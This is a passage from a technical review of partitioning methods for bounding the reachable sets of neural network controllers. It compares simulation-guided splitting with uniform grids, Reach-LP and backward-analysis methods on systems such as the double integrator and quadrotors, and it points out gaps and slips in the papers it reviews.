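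The second comparison used the robot arm from the SG experiments, with the same range of joint angles. The algorithms again had two seconds to bound the convex hull of the possible positions of the arm's end. Compared with SG with IBP, GSG or AGSG with IBP reduced the error by 80%, a factor of five, and AGSG with CROWN reduced it by 96%, a factor of about 25.

But both tests measured the error against a convex hull, while SG stops splitting a cell once the bound fits inside the sampled box, even if the bound extends beyond the hull, as with cell A above. Giving SG more time would not fix this. Some of the 79% and 80% improvements may therefore come from testing cells against the convex hull rather than from splitting the worst cell first. A version of SG that used the convex hull test would separate these effects, but the experiments didn't include one.

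### Averages over ten random networks

A larger experiment covered four types of network and included box bounds, which SG is designed for. Everett and colleagues generated ten random networks of each type and allowed up to 100 propagator calls per run, enough for about 50 cells. One type was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence of inputs, of which only the last was uncertain.

On (2, 100, 2) networks, changing the propagator from IBP to CROWN reduced SG's average error from 4.06 to 0.0123, a factor of about 330. A single CROWN call on the whole input set had an error of 3.3, lower than SG's error with up to 100 IBP calls. A CROWN call takes more computation than an IBP call, so the gain per second is smaller than the gain per call.

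Splitting also helped CROWN more than it helped IBP. SG reduced the error from 78 by a factor of about 19 with IBP, and by a factor of about 270 with CROWN. The paper doesn't discuss why, but a plausible reason is that smaller cells tighten CROWN's bounds in two ways. In a network with one hidden layer, halving a cell's width roughly halves the number of unstable neurons and halves the gap between the bounding lines and the ReLU at those that remain. CROWN's total slack then falls about fourfold, while IBP's falls about twofold.

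The greedy order had a much less consistent effect. The table gives the average errors for box bounds. The last two columns convert these errors into side lengths, as multiples of the true length, assuming the extra area or volume is spread evenly over the sides.

| Networks | Propagator | Error with SG | Error with GSG | Side length with SG | Side length with GSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 100, 2) | CROWN | 0.0123 | 0.0532 | 1.006 | 1.026 |
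| Deep | CROWN | 0.203 | 0.118 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| (4, 100, 10) | CROWN | 817 | 552 | 1.96 | 1.88 |
| LSTM | IBP | 5.55 | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.43 |

GSG had a lower error than SG on three of the four network types. The clearest improvement was on the deep networks, where it reduced the error by 42%. On the (4, 100, 10) networks, the error fell from 817 to 552, but because these networks have ten outputs, this makes the sides of the box only about 4% shorter. On the (2, 100, 2) networks, GSG's error was more than four times SG's, although both bounds were within 3% of the true side lengths.

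Everett and colleagues don't explain this reversal. They say their algorithms improve on existing methods "by orders of magnitude". That is true when GSG with CROWN is compared with SG with IBP, but on the (2, 100, 2) networks all of the improvement came from CROWN.

There are at least two possible explanations, both inferences. One is that the largest excess doesn't always add the most to the area, because the outputs can have very different ranges and the samples can fall short by different amounts on different sides. The other is chance, since a single bad run can strongly affect an average over ten networks. If GSG had matched SG's average on nine of them, an error of about 0.42 on the tenth would have raised its average to 0.0532.

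There is also some evidence that the results in this experiment don't all come from the same random networks. For the LSTMs, the reported error of IBP without splitting is 116 against the true box but only 11.3 against the true convex hull. A convex hull is never larger than the box around it, so on the same networks the second error should be at least as large as the first. If SG and GSG also ran on different networks, chance could have contributed even more to the reversal.

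Rerunning the experiment with many more networks would help settle the question. The instructions in StanfordASL's *nn_robustness_analysis*, a copy of the original code, include an example of GSG with CROWN but still list replicating these averages as a to-do.

### Five times less computation

The paper's main claim about speed comes from another version of the arm experiment, with ReLU activations instead of tanh. Everett and colleagues plotted error against computing time for the combinations of partitioner and propagator. GSG with CROWN almost always had the best tradeoff and needed about a fifth of the computation that SG with IBP did to reach the same accuracy.

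This figure, which is for convex hulls, again combines both changes. The plots also compare partitioners that share a propagator, and in those comparisons GSG and AGSG did better than SG as the bounds became tighter. This only partly matches the one-dimensional example, where GSG's advantage is greatest in the middle of a run and disappears once SG has had time to finish. For convex hulls, however, SG never catches up, because it has stopped splitting some of the cells that affect the hull.

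### Choosing actions from lower bounds

Everett and colleagues also used GSG inside a controller to help a simulated agent avoid collisions with another moving agent. A network with 11 inputs estimated the long-term reward of each of 11 possible actions. It was trained on perfect measurements, but in the test the other agent's position was uncertain by up to 0.5 metres. At every step, the controller computed the lowest reward each action could have for any position in this range, and chose the action whose lowest reward was highest.

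This needs only lower bounds on the network's outputs. An earlier version of the controller used Fast-Lin, a propagator similar to CROWN, without splitting, and its lower bounds were so pessimistic that the agent was too cautious. With GSG and CROWN, the agent reached its goal much faster and still avoided the other agent. The paper reports a 22% improvement in navigation efficiency. The experiment shows that tighter bounds can improve a controller's behaviour, but it doesn't test whether GSG's order is better than SG's.

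It is also a favourable case for splitting, because most of the 11 inputs were known exactly. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain inputs, so Everett recommends splitting for networks with few inputs, or with uncertainty in only a few of them.

### When the goal is to settle as many starting states as possible

GSG's rule works less well for some other goals. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to four simulated systems whose controllers act on camera images. A second network generates the image for each state, so the verifier can bound the whole loop over 20 steps. The goal is to cover as much of the initial set as possible with cells in which every state provably satisfies the specification or every state provably violates it. A cell remains undecided if its bounds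 are too loose or if it contains states of both kinds.

Their version of GSG simulates trajectories from each cell and measures how far the cell's bound extends beyond them. It then halves the cell with the largest excess, always along the widest dimension, because Everett and colleagues don't specify which dimension to cut.

Geng and colleagues compared this with a uniform grid and with methods that use a Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to 1,000 simulated trajectories. The model predicts how clearly each starting state satisfies or violates the specification. These methods then prioritize large cells that the verifier can probably decide, and skip verifier calls where the model's prediction is uncertain. Their own method also chooses the cut differently, and for most cells it cuts the dimension that changes the controller's actions most.

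All the methods in the table used the same propagator. They had 400 seconds for the systems with two state variables and 800 seconds for those with four. The table shows the percentage of the initial set that was still undecided at the end.

| System | State variables | Uniform grid | GSG | Gaussian process, widest dimension | Geng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
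| Pendulum | 2 | 22.68 | 37.37 | 12.64 | 4.31 |
| CartPole | 4 | 27.46 | 33.29 | 17.94 | 8.18 |
| Braking car | 4 | 87.21 | 96.28 | 76.39 | 55.55 |

GSG did worse than the uniform grid on three of the systems and no better on MountainCar, where it took longer to settle 90% of the initial set (100 seconds, compared with 76). Geng and colleagues attribute its weak results to cutting the widest dimension and to the time spent on simulations. The simulations took 95 to 123 seconds on the systems with four state variables.

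Neither seems to be the full explanation. One of the Gaussian process methods in the table also cuts the widest dimension, and it left much less undecided than GSG on the three harder systems. On Pendulum, GSG's simulations took only 44 of the 400 seconds, yet it left almost three times as much undecided. Much of the difference probably comes from which cells each method tries first and which calls it skips. A cell with a very large excess has a very loose bound, so the bounds on its halves are often still too loose for the verifier to decide. The partitioner has to deal with that cell eventually to tighten a bound on the whole reachable set, but leaving it until last often settles more starting states in a fixed time.

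## The double integrator: simulation guidance moved to the whole feedback loop

In 2021, Everett and colleagues extended simulation guidance from the network's output to the whole feedback loop, so the algorithm splits the set of initial states.

This requires a propagator that takes a set of initial states and bounds the state at every later step, such as their Reach-LP. Their experiments show that Reach-LP with a uniform grid gives much tighter bounds than SG applied to the controller alone. However, they didn't measure how much simulation guidance adds to Reach-LP.

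Their main test system is the double integrator, with position p, velocity v and force u. Each step lasts one second:

p′ = p + v + 0.5u

v′ = v + u

Everett and colleagues trained the controller, a small ReLU network, on 2,420 examples to imitate model predictive control, which here plans ten steps ahead before each action.

### How Reach-LP keeps the control tied to the state

For any state x in the current box, CROWN bounds the control between two linear functions:

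Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α

Reach-LP substitutes these functions into the dynamics. To find an upper limit on the i-th state variable, it uses the upper function if a larger control increases that variable, and the lower function otherwise. In the first case, this gives

xᵢ′ ≤ Mx + n, where M = Aᵢ + BᵢΨ and n = Bᵢα + cᵢ + ω̄ᵢ

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the i-th rows of A and B, and ω̄ᵢ is the largest possible disturbance. M combines the state's direct effect on the next state with its effect through the controller, so the two can partly cancel. If the current box has centre x̊ and half-widths ε, the largest value of the right-hand side is

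Mx̊ + |M|ε + n

because each state variable can be at whichever end of its range makes the sum larger. The lower limit has the same form, with |M|ε subtracted instead of added and the other linear function in place of the first. Reach-LP repeats this for each side of the next box, and then uses that box as the starting set for the following step.

For example, suppose the position is between 2.5 and 3 and the velocity is between −0.25 and 0.25, the initial set that Harapanahalli and colleagues later used for this system. Suppose the network computes u = −0.2p − 0.8v on this box, and CROWN's two functions lie 0.1 above and 0.1 below it. For the upper limit on the next position, M is (0.9, 0.6) and n is 0.05, so the limit is 0.9 × 2.75 + (0.9 + 0.6) × 0.25 + 0.05 = 2.9.

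The table compares the resulting box with the boxes from treating the control as independent of the state.

| Information about the control | Next position | Next velocity | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN's range for u, independent of the state | 1.8 to 3.15 | −1.15 to 0.05 | 1.62 |
| Exact range of u, independent of the state | 1.85 to 3.1 | −1.05 to −0.05 | 1.25 |
| CROWN's linear functions (Reach-LP) | 2.05 to 2.9 | −0.75 to −0.35 | 0.34 |
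| The controller itself (true box) | 2.1 to 2.85 | −0.65 to −0.45 | 0.15 |

The second row shows the best result SG could achieve by splitting the network's inputs, since splitting can at best give the exact range of u. That range reduces the area by 23%, while Reach-LP reduces it by 79% without splitting.

Reach-LP can also bound the next state in directions other than the coordinate axes, which produces a polygon instead of a box. This is another way to limit the wrapping effect, since a polygon can fit a rotated set better than an upright box. Everett and colleagues tried shapes with 4, 8 and 35 sides. More sides gave tighter bounds, but the computing time grew in proportion to the number of sides.

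If the starting set is a polygon, Reach-LP has to solve a linear program for each side. For boxes, the formula above gives the same answer faster, reducing the time for one cell on the double integrator from 0.229 to 0.017 seconds.

### Closed-loop GSG, line by line

Everett and colleagues also adapted GSG, their greedy partitioner for isolated networks, to the feedback loop. The new version works in these steps:

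- Choose N initial states at random, uniformly from the initial set.
- Simulate the loop from each of them for the full number of time steps.
- Take the smallest box around the simulated states at each time step. This gives a separate sampled hull for every step.
- Run the propagator on the whole initial set, which returns a bound for every step, and put the set and its bounds on a list.
- Take the cell with the largest excess off the list.
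- If the cell's bounds lie inside the sampled hulls at all time steps, store them and don't split the cell again.
- Otherwise, cut the cell in half, run the propagator on both halves and put them on the list.
- Stop when the list is empty, or after a set time or number of propagator calls. For each time step, return the union of the bounds of all the cells, including those still on the list.

One propagator call now covers the whole trajectory. On the double integrator, a call on one cell runs CROWN five times, once per time step. As before, the samples can't make the result unsound.

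The pseudocode doesn't specify how to combine the excess at different time steps, but the method described in the text appears to use only the final step. That suits proofs about where the system ends up, but it can put the wrong cell first if the danger comes earlier. For example, suppose one cell's bound extends 0.3 beyond the hull at step two and fits at all other steps, while another's extends 0.05 beyond it only at step five, the final step. GSG would then split the second cell first, even if the first cell's bound overlaps a danger region. Ranking cells by their largest excess at any step would avoid this.

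The printed pseudocode also contains two slips. First, it starts the returned union with the bound on the whole initial set, so the result could never be tighter than without splitting. The union was presumably meant to start empty, as it does in the same paper's uniform partitioner. Second, the loop continues while the list is not empty *or* the termination condition holds, but it should continue only while the list is not empty *and* the budget has not run out.

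The budget is essential because the list rarely becomes empty. If the simulations miss even a small part of the reachable set, at least one cell contains a state that leads outside the sampled hull. A sound bound for that cell can't fit inside the hull, however small the cell is.

### Fewer cells fit as the number of steps grows

GSG saves computation when it can leave large cells unsplit. This becomes harder over several steps, because the propagator's overestimate usually grows and a cell must fit inside the hull at every step.

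In the one-dimensional loop x′ = x − 0.5x, x again starts between −1 and 1, and the verifier bounds x and u separately. If the sampled hull is exact, it is ±0.5 after one step and ±0.25 after two. For the cell from 0 to 0.5, the verifier's bound after one step is −0.25 to 0.5. This fits inside the hull, so GSG doesn't split the cell in a one-step analysis. After two steps, the bound is −0.5 to 0.625, which extends beyond the hull, so GSG has to split the cell in a two-step analysis.

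Over five steps, a cell's bound becomes about 7.6 times as wide as the cell, while the hull shrinks to a width of 0.0625. No cell wider than about 0.008 can fit inside it. GSG then has to split almost everything, and its extra calls on the larger cells are mostly wasted:

| Time steps | Uniform grid | GSG calls for the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 calls | 39 |
| 5 | 256 calls | 499 |

In the five-step case, GSG ends with 250 cells, only six fewer than the grid. It would save more cells if they were much smaller, because cells near the middle could then stay larger than those at the ends.

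This propagator is unusually loose, and a tighter method like Reach-LP lets larger cells fit. But the same problem can still arise when the bounds grow much faster than the true reachable set.

Another approach reduces the growth itself. Boxing the state after every step causes the wrapping effect, so in 2022 the developers of *nfl_veripy* added a propagator that bounds the state several steps ahead with a single linear program. Long horizons are still difficult. According to MIT Communication Lab's *Annotated PhD Thesis Proposal* (2025), interval-based reachability still "needs further advancement" before it can handle realistic verification problems.

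### What noise requires of the samples

Reach-LP can also handle disturbances and measurement errors with known limits by allowing for the worst case. The term n in the formula above includes the largest disturbance. For measurement errors, Reach-LP enlarges the box of possible network inputs, then adds the largest effect the error could have on the control through CROWN's slopes.

The simulations need to include these disturbances and errors too, with new values at every step. The pseudocode specifies random sampling only for the initial states. Everett and colleagues assume that the noise has known limits but an unknown distribution, so anyone who implements the algorithm has to choose how to sample the noise. Any values within the limits produce states that the system can reach.

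Suppose the one-dimensional loop has a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction, so that x′ = 0.5x + ω. After five steps, the true range is ±0.225. The initial state accounts for ±0.031 of this and the disturbances for ±0.194. If the simulations leave out the disturbances, the sampled hull is at most ±0.031. But even a single starting state can lead to final states across a range 0.39 wide, so no cell's bound can fit inside the hull. GSG would keep splitting cells even when that can't improve the final bound.

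Random disturbances only partly solve this. A trajectory ends near the edge of the true range only if it has an extreme starting state and disturbances near the same limit at nearly every step. If the starting state and disturbances are all uniformly distributed, a simulation has about a 1 in 3.7 million chance of ending within 0.0125 of the upper edge, which is about 6% of the distance from the edge to the centre. Without disturbances, the chance of ending in the corresponding 6% is 1 in 36.

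A simple improvement is to add trajectories in which the disturbances stay at their limits. In this loop, two such trajectories are enough to make the hull exact. One starts at 1 with the disturbance always at 0.1, and the other starts at −1 with the disturbance always at −0.1. With a neural network in the loop, the worst combination of disturbances is harder to guess, but such trajectories can still extend the hull.

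Everett and colleagues tested their six-variable quadrotor model with measurement errors of up to 0.001 and disturbances of up to 0.005. They didn't use guided splitting for the bounds they reported, so the test doesn't show how well GSG works with noise.

### Six results on the double integrator

The main comparison includes two methods that bound the control separately from the state. One runs CROWN once per time step on the whole box of possible states. The other runs SG with IBP on the controller's inputs, with a tolerance of 0.1, and combines the result with the dynamics.

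It also includes Reach-SDP, which Hu, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas introduced in 2020. Like Reach-LP, it analyses the network and the dynamics together, but it uses semidefinite programming, which gives tighter bounds and takes much longer, especially for deep networks. With ten hidden layers, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds on this system, while Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds.

The last column converts the errors into side lengths in the same way as for the random networks.

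| Method | Time (seconds) | Error | Side length, as a multiple of the true length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN on the controller alone | 0.023 | 654,556 | 809 |
| SG with IBP on the controller alone | 0.888 | 70,218 | 265 |
| Reach-LP, one cell | 0.017 | 1,590 | 40 |
| Reach-LP, 16 uniform cells | 0.263 | 34 | 5.9 |
| Reach-SDP, one cell | 42.57 | 207 | 14 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 uniform cells | 670.26 | 12 | 3.6 |

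SG's error was about 44 times that of Reach-LP with one cell, and SG took 52 times as long. So on this system, guided splitting of the network alone was much less effective than an unsplit bound on the whole loop. A smaller tolerance could not have restored the link between control and state.

That link has a large effect because its benefit compounds with each step. The first and third methods in the table both use CROWN without splitting, but their errors differ by a factor of about 410. If these errors are for the fifth step, keeping the link reduced the area by an average factor of 3.3 per step, compared with 4.8 in the one-step example above.

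### Tightening per unit of computation

Splitting into 16 cells takes about 16 times as much computation, but its effect depends on the propagator.

| Change | Change in time | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN on the controller alone → SG with IBP on the controller alone | 39 times longer | 9.3 times smaller |
| Reach-LP, one cell → 16 cells | 15.5 times longer | 47 times smaller |
| Reach-SDP, one cell → 16 cells | 15.7 times longer | 17 times smaller |

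For Reach-LP, the error fell about three times as much as the computing time rose. For Reach-SDP, the error fell by about the same factor as the time rose. Switching from CROWN to SG on the controller reduced the error by much less than it increased the time.

Reach-LP also improved faster than the interval method in the one-dimensional loop, where halving the cell width halves the excess width. With 16 cells, Reach-LP's excess side length fell from about 39 to 4.9 times the true length. The cells were presumably in a 4 × 4 grid, each a quarter as wide as the initial set in both directions, so the excess fell by a factor of about 2.8 each time the cell width halved. The likely reason is the same as for isolated networks, where CROWN gained more from splitting than IBP did.

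This suggests that a slightly finer grid could match the tightest result in the table. If another halving at least halves the excess again, Reach-LP with 64 cells would have an error of about 11. At the measured speed, that would take about one second, compared with 670 seconds for Reach-SDP with 16 cells.

The paper's main claim is that its approach gives bounds five times tighter than Reach-SDP and computes them 150 times faster. The comparison is between Reach-LP with 16 uniform cells and Reach-SDP with one cell, and the exact ratios in the table are 6.1 and 162. With a linear program solver, Reach-LP took 3.308 seconds for the 16 cells, which is 13 times faster than Reach-SDP. Replacing the linear program with the closed-form solution made it another 12.5 times faster.

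An earlier version of the work has the same pattern but different errors. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, always used the linear program. They reported these results:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP, one cell | 0.63 | 848 |
| Reach-LP, 16 uniform cells | 9.87 | 19.87 |
| Reach-SDP, one cell | 20.31 | 206 |
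| Reach-SDP, 16 uniform cells | 347.14 | 19.35 |

In this version, splitting made Reach-LP's error 43 times smaller for 15.7 times the computation, which is close to the later result. But Reach-LP's errors are almost twice as large in the later paper, while the error for unsplit Reach-SDP barely changed. Neither paper explains this. The closed form can't be the cause, because it returns the same bounds as the linear program. The comparison between the two methods is therefore less certain than the benefit of splitting Reach-LP.

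In the earlier paper, this benefit changed the outcome of a safety check. The specification required the mass to finish within 0.25 of the origin in both position and velocity, and to avoid a region on the way. Reach-LP could prove this with 16 cells but not with one.

### The missing measurement for closed-loop GSG

All of these gains from splitting with Reach-LP come from uniform grids. Everett and colleagues show closed-loop GSG only in a figure, where the bounds move closer to the simulated states as the algorithm splits the initial set. They call the propagator "CL-CROWN" in the text, which is also the name of the much looser method in the first row of the main table, but the figure's caption identifies it as Reach-LP. They give no table of computing time against error for closed-loop GSG and do not compare it with a uniform grid.

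The figure shows that GSG produces cells of different sizes and that splitting tightens the bounds, but not that choosing cells by their excess is more efficient than splitting them all equally. It also doesn't establish which partitioning scheme is best for closed loops, which the earlier paper lists as an open question.

GSG makes extra calls on larger cells, so it has only eight cells after 15 calls. For it to beat the uniform grid here, those eight cells would have to give a tighter bound than the grid's 16.

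GSG also probably couldn't have left many cells unsplit at this stage. With 16 uniform cells, the final box is 5.9 times too long on each side, so the bounds of at least some cells must be longer than the entire reachable set. If the bounds of most other cells are similar, few or none of them fit inside the sampled hull. GSG could still do better than the grid by splitting the worst cells first, or by cutting one state variable more often than the other.

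The released code doesn't fill this gap. In StanfordASL's copy, the example command for GSG runs on an isolated network with a two-second limit, and the closed-loop example uses no partitioner. The instructions for *nfl_veripy* don't give a default number of samples or a stopping rule for closed-loop GSG either. Anyone using only the paper and these instructions to repeat the experiment in the figure would have to guess both.

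Two years later, Harapanahalli and colleagues measured closed-loop GSG against uniform grids on the double integrator, as did *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*.

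## Backward analysis: guided splitting of the states that could lead to danger

In 2022, guided splitting did beat uniform grids on the double integrator, but in backward rather than forward analysis. Forward analysis bounds where the system can go from the initial set, while backward analysis bounds the states from which the controller will drive the system into a danger region. If the backward bound doesn't overlap the initial set at any step up to a time limit, the system is safe for that long.

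Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, demonstrated the advantage with a simulated ground robot. A square obstacle surrounds the origin, and the robot starts about five units to its left. The controller steers above the obstacle from some starting positions and below it from others. A forward bound with one box per step must contain both routes, so it also covers the obstacle between them. Splitting the initial set would help only if a cut followed the boundary between the two behaviours almost exactly. The forward analysis took 0.5 seconds and was inconclusive. The backward analysis, with 16 uniform cells, took 2.35 seconds and proved the robot safe for nine steps, because its bounds stayed close to the obstacle.

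### States that could reach danger and states that will

A verifier can't simply run a network in reverse, because a ReLU output of zero could have come from any negative input and many weight matrices have no inverse. According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), no scalable algorithm yet solves the backward problem directly. CROWN can bound the network without inverting it, but it needs a range of inputs, and the danger region only gives a range for the next state.

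Rober and colleagues get the missing range by distinguishing two sets:

- The backreachable set contains every state from which *some* control within the system's limits leads into the danger region in one step.
- The backprojection set contains every state from which the network's own control leads there.

The backreachable set doesn't depend on the network, so it is easy to put a box around it. It also contains the whole backprojection set, so CROWN can safely use this box as its range of inputs. Each step back in time then works as follows:

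- Find the box around the backreachable set by solving two linear programs per state variable, one for each end of its range.
- Run CROWN on this box to get linear functions above and below the control.
- Solve two more linear programs per variable to find the range of states that could reach the danger region with some control between those functions.

For example, take the one-dimensional loop x′ = x + u with the two-ReLU controller u = −0.5x. Suppose u ranges from −1 to 1 and the danger region is 0.4 to 0.5. The backprojection set is 0.8 to 1, since the controller halves x. The backreachable set is −0.6 to 1.5, which is more than ten times as wide. CROWN's linear functions are loose over such a large range and give a bound of 0.52 to 1.11 on the backprojection set, so the backreachable set is the one to split.

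### Choosing cells with a box of hits

The ground robot analysis used a uniform grid. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, replaced it with a guided algorithm that does use simulations. For each time step, it works like this:

- Choose random states in the backreachable box, simulate the loop forward from each, and keep the ones that reach the danger region. The smallest box around these hits is the estimate of the backprojection set.
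- Put the backreachable box on a list as the only cell.
- Take the cell with the highest score off the list. If it contains hits, cut it so that they all end up on one side. Otherwise, cut it in half.
- Score both pieces by their L1 distance from the box of hits, which adds up the distances along each axis.
- Check whether any state in each piece could reach the danger region under CROWN's bounds. If not, or if the piece is already at the minimum volume, set its score to zero and don't split it again.
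- Stop when the number of cells reaches the budget or the top cell needs no more splitting.

The box of hits plays the same role as the sampled hull in forward analysis. There is no reason to split inside it, and missing some hits can't make the result unsound.

This score measures how far away the cell itself is, whereas GSG's excess depends on the cell's *bound*. A distant cell that passes the check can stretch the overall bound a long way, so it makes sense to split it early.

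In the one-dimensional example, suppose the hits lie between 0.81 and 0.98, and the algorithm makes its first cut at 0.81.

| Cells | Bound on the backprojection set |
|---|---|
| −0.6 to 1.5 (no split) | 0.52 to 1.11 |
| −0.6 to 0.45 and 0.45 to 1.5 (cut in half) | 0.38 to 1.00 |
| −0.6 to 0.81 and 0.81 to 1.5 (cut at the hits) | 0.79 to 1.00 |
| True set | 0.80 to 1.00 |

Cutting at the edge of the hits makes the bound almost exact, while cutting in half makes it slightly wider than it is with no split, because CROWN uses a different linear lower bound for the ReLU in the left cell. So the samples can help decide where to cut as well as which cell to cut.

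### Guided and uniform splitting compared

Rober and colleagues bounded the double integrator's backprojection sets for five steps. They used a uniform grid of 100 × 100 cells to find the lowest error that splitting could achieve. The guided algorithm reached this error in about two seconds, while a uniform 12 × 12 grid hadn't reached it after five seconds. Much of the uniform grid's computation was on parts of the backreachable set far from any state that leads to danger.

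Changing the linear programs also helped. The earlier method, BReach-LP, requires only that the next state lie in the next step's box. The newer one, HyBReach-LP, requires the whole trajectory to pass through every later box and end in the danger region. With the same software improvements, both took about 0.85 seconds, but the final error was 24.5 for BReach-LP and 4.68 for HyBReach-LP.

For the ground robot, HyBReach-LP proved safety in 2.0 seconds with 12 guided cells, only slightly faster than the earlier method, which took 2.35 seconds with 16 uniform cells. However, guided splitting has little room to reduce computation time in two-dimensional problems.

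The difference was much larger for a linear model of a quadrotor with six state variables. A uniform grid needed five intervals per axis, or 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, to prove that the quadrotor avoids an obstacle, while the guided algorithm was limited to 750 cells.

| Method | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 3,796 |
| Uniform grid, faster setup of the linear programs | 2,064 |
| Uniform grid, also skipping linear programs that can't change the bound | 1,365 |
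| Guided cells, with both improvements | 28 |

With everything else equal, guided splitting was 49 times faster. The number of cells fell by a factor of about 21, so each cell also took less time, probably because the algorithm could skip more of the linear programs.

This proof needed only one step back in time, because the bound on the one-step backprojection set lay entirely inside the obstacle region. If a trajectory entered the region from outside, its last state before entering would be outside the region but in the backprojection set. No such state exists, so a quadrotor that starts outside the region can never enter it.

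The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from simulations. The guided algorithm also stops splitting cells that provably can't reach the danger region, a check that requires no samples. A version that kept this check but always cut cells in half would separate the two effects, but the experiments didn't include one. The uniform grid had to use the same number of intervals on every axis, and a grid with fewer cuts on the less important axes might have needed far fewer cells.

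Rober and colleagues also analysed a nonlinear ground robot, using an exact encoding of the network instead of guided splitting. The bounds extended unexpectedly far to the right of the obstacle, which led them to a flaw in the controller. The controller represents headings as angles from 0 to 2π, so "right" is close to 0 just above the horizontal axis and close to 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output has to pass through π somewhere between the two, which sends the robot left into the obstacle. Simulations from the suspicious region confirmed this.

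### Splitting the danger region as well

In forward analysis, each cell of the initial set keeps its own bounds through every later step. The backward algorithm splits a new backreachable set at each step, and the verifier merges the cells into one box before continuing. This loses the tight CROWN bounds for the individual cells, so the verifier has to use looser bounds that hold over the whole merged box when it goes back another step.

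This leaves a minimum error that splitting the current backreachable set more finely can't remove. Trajectories that satisfy the loose bounds can still pass through parts of the earlier boxes from which the real system never reaches danger. In *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) found that such a minimum remains even when the boxes can rotate to fit the sets better.

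They solve this by splitting the danger region too. Each piece has its own, smaller backprojection sets, so the boxes stay smaller and CROWN's bounds stay tighter throughout the analysis. Everett and colleagues had already split a target region in 2021, with grids from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16, but only for one step. The hybrid method uses a uniform grid for the danger region and guided cells for each backreachable set. For n state variables and τ steps, it solves up to 2nτ linear programs for each pair of a target cell and a backreachable cell.

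The tests again used the double integrator, with five steps and five randomly placed target regions. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

| Target cells | Guided cells per target cell | Result | Linear programs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | Error at its floor | 2,880 |
| 4 | 144 | Error at a lower floor | 11,520 |
| 16 | 9 | Error close to zero | 2,880 |

The top and bottom rows have the same limit on linear programs, but the row that splits both sets is much more accurate. The hybrid method reduced the error by nearly a factor of ten for the same computing time. Splitting only the danger region gave the worst results, because the backreachable sets remained large even for small targets.

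The tests don't show whether this works in higher dimensions. Halving each axis of a six-variable target already produces 64 cells, and each cell needs its own guided splitting at every step.

### When almost no simulation hits the target

In backward analysis, only the simulations that reach the danger region contribute to the estimate, and these can be very rare. Forward analysis doesn't have this problem because every simulation adds a point to the sampled hull.

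In the one-dimensional example, a random state in the backreachable set has a 1 in 10.5 chance of being a hit. For a system made of six independent copies of this loop, all six have to hit at once, so the chance falls to about 1 in 1.3 million. Splitting the target lowers it further. Halving the width of each copy's danger region hardly shrinks the backreachable set, because the control limits account for most of that set's width, so the chance falls to about 1 in 74 million.

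A good controller also makes hits rarer. If it always avoids the obstacle, the true backprojection set is empty and no simulation will find a hit. The published algorithm doesn't define the distance score for this case. It could still split cells in half and rule them out with its check, but the samples would no longer guide the splitting.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in a related problem. The paper tests BURNS, a tool that uses samples to find states that are certain to reach a goal. On an aircraft model with six state variables, BURNS struggled to find suitable states with up to 50 million samples, and memory limits ruled out using more. The paper's own methods first compute a sound bound on the states that could reach the goal, then sample only inside it.

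The same idea could help guided splitting. In the six-copy example, sampling inside the unsplit bound of 0.52 to 1.11 would raise the chance of a hit from 1 in 1.3 million to about 1 in 670.

### Shrinking the domain instead of splitting it

The bound can also be used without samples. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) runs CROWN repeatedly, each time on the bound from the previous run. In the one-dimensional example, the first run gives 0.52 to 1.11. The network is linear over this range, so the second run gives the true set, 0.8 to 1. The guided cut in the table above also takes two CROWN runs, but its result is slightly looser.

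DRIP also uses polygons instead of boxes. Without any splitting, its error on the double integrator was 371 times lower than BReach-LP's, for a similar computing time of about 0.3 seconds. DRIP can also be combined with splitting. For the ground robot, it used four target cells to prove that the robot never enters the obstacle from outside.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) uses the danger region to tighten the bounds on neurons inside the network. On the six-variable quadrotor, its method took 214 seconds without splitting, compared with 662 seconds for an older method with 15,625 cells. The paper reports a bound 257 times smaller, although the volumes in its table differ by a factor of about 2,570. Neither this paper nor the DRIP paper compares its method with guided splitting, so the size of the improvement over it is unknown.

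Akinwande and colleagues extended DRIP's repeated refinement to nonlinear systems. Their version starts from the system's whole operating region, so it doesn't need known control limits. For the six-variable aircraft model, refinement reduced the volume of the bounds by a factor of about 200.

Rober, the lead developer of the guided and hybrid algorithms, has also moved away from splitting. In the PhD thesis proposal *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (2025), Rober writes that guided strategies, including the hybrid one, "ultimately suffer from the curse of dimensionality". Rober's newer forward method refines bounds only where the safety check requires it. It verified a nonlinear six-variable quadrotor in 32 seconds, while an approach that splits the initial set failed.

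Rober still sees a use for simulations during training, where the bounds don't have to be sound because a separate check follows. An early version of this idea took 0.33 seconds to estimate reachable sets from simulations, compared with 31.80 seconds for a sound method.

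## The double integrator again: splitting by contraction rate compared with splitting by samples

In 2023, Harapanahalli and colleagues published the missing timing comparison between closed-loop GSG and a uniform grid on the double integrator. GSG did worse, with bounds that covered a much larger area for similar computing times. The best results came from their method, ReachMM-CG, which uses no simulations. It estimates how fast each cell's box is growing and splits the boxes that are about to become too wide.

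### Following a box as if it were a single state

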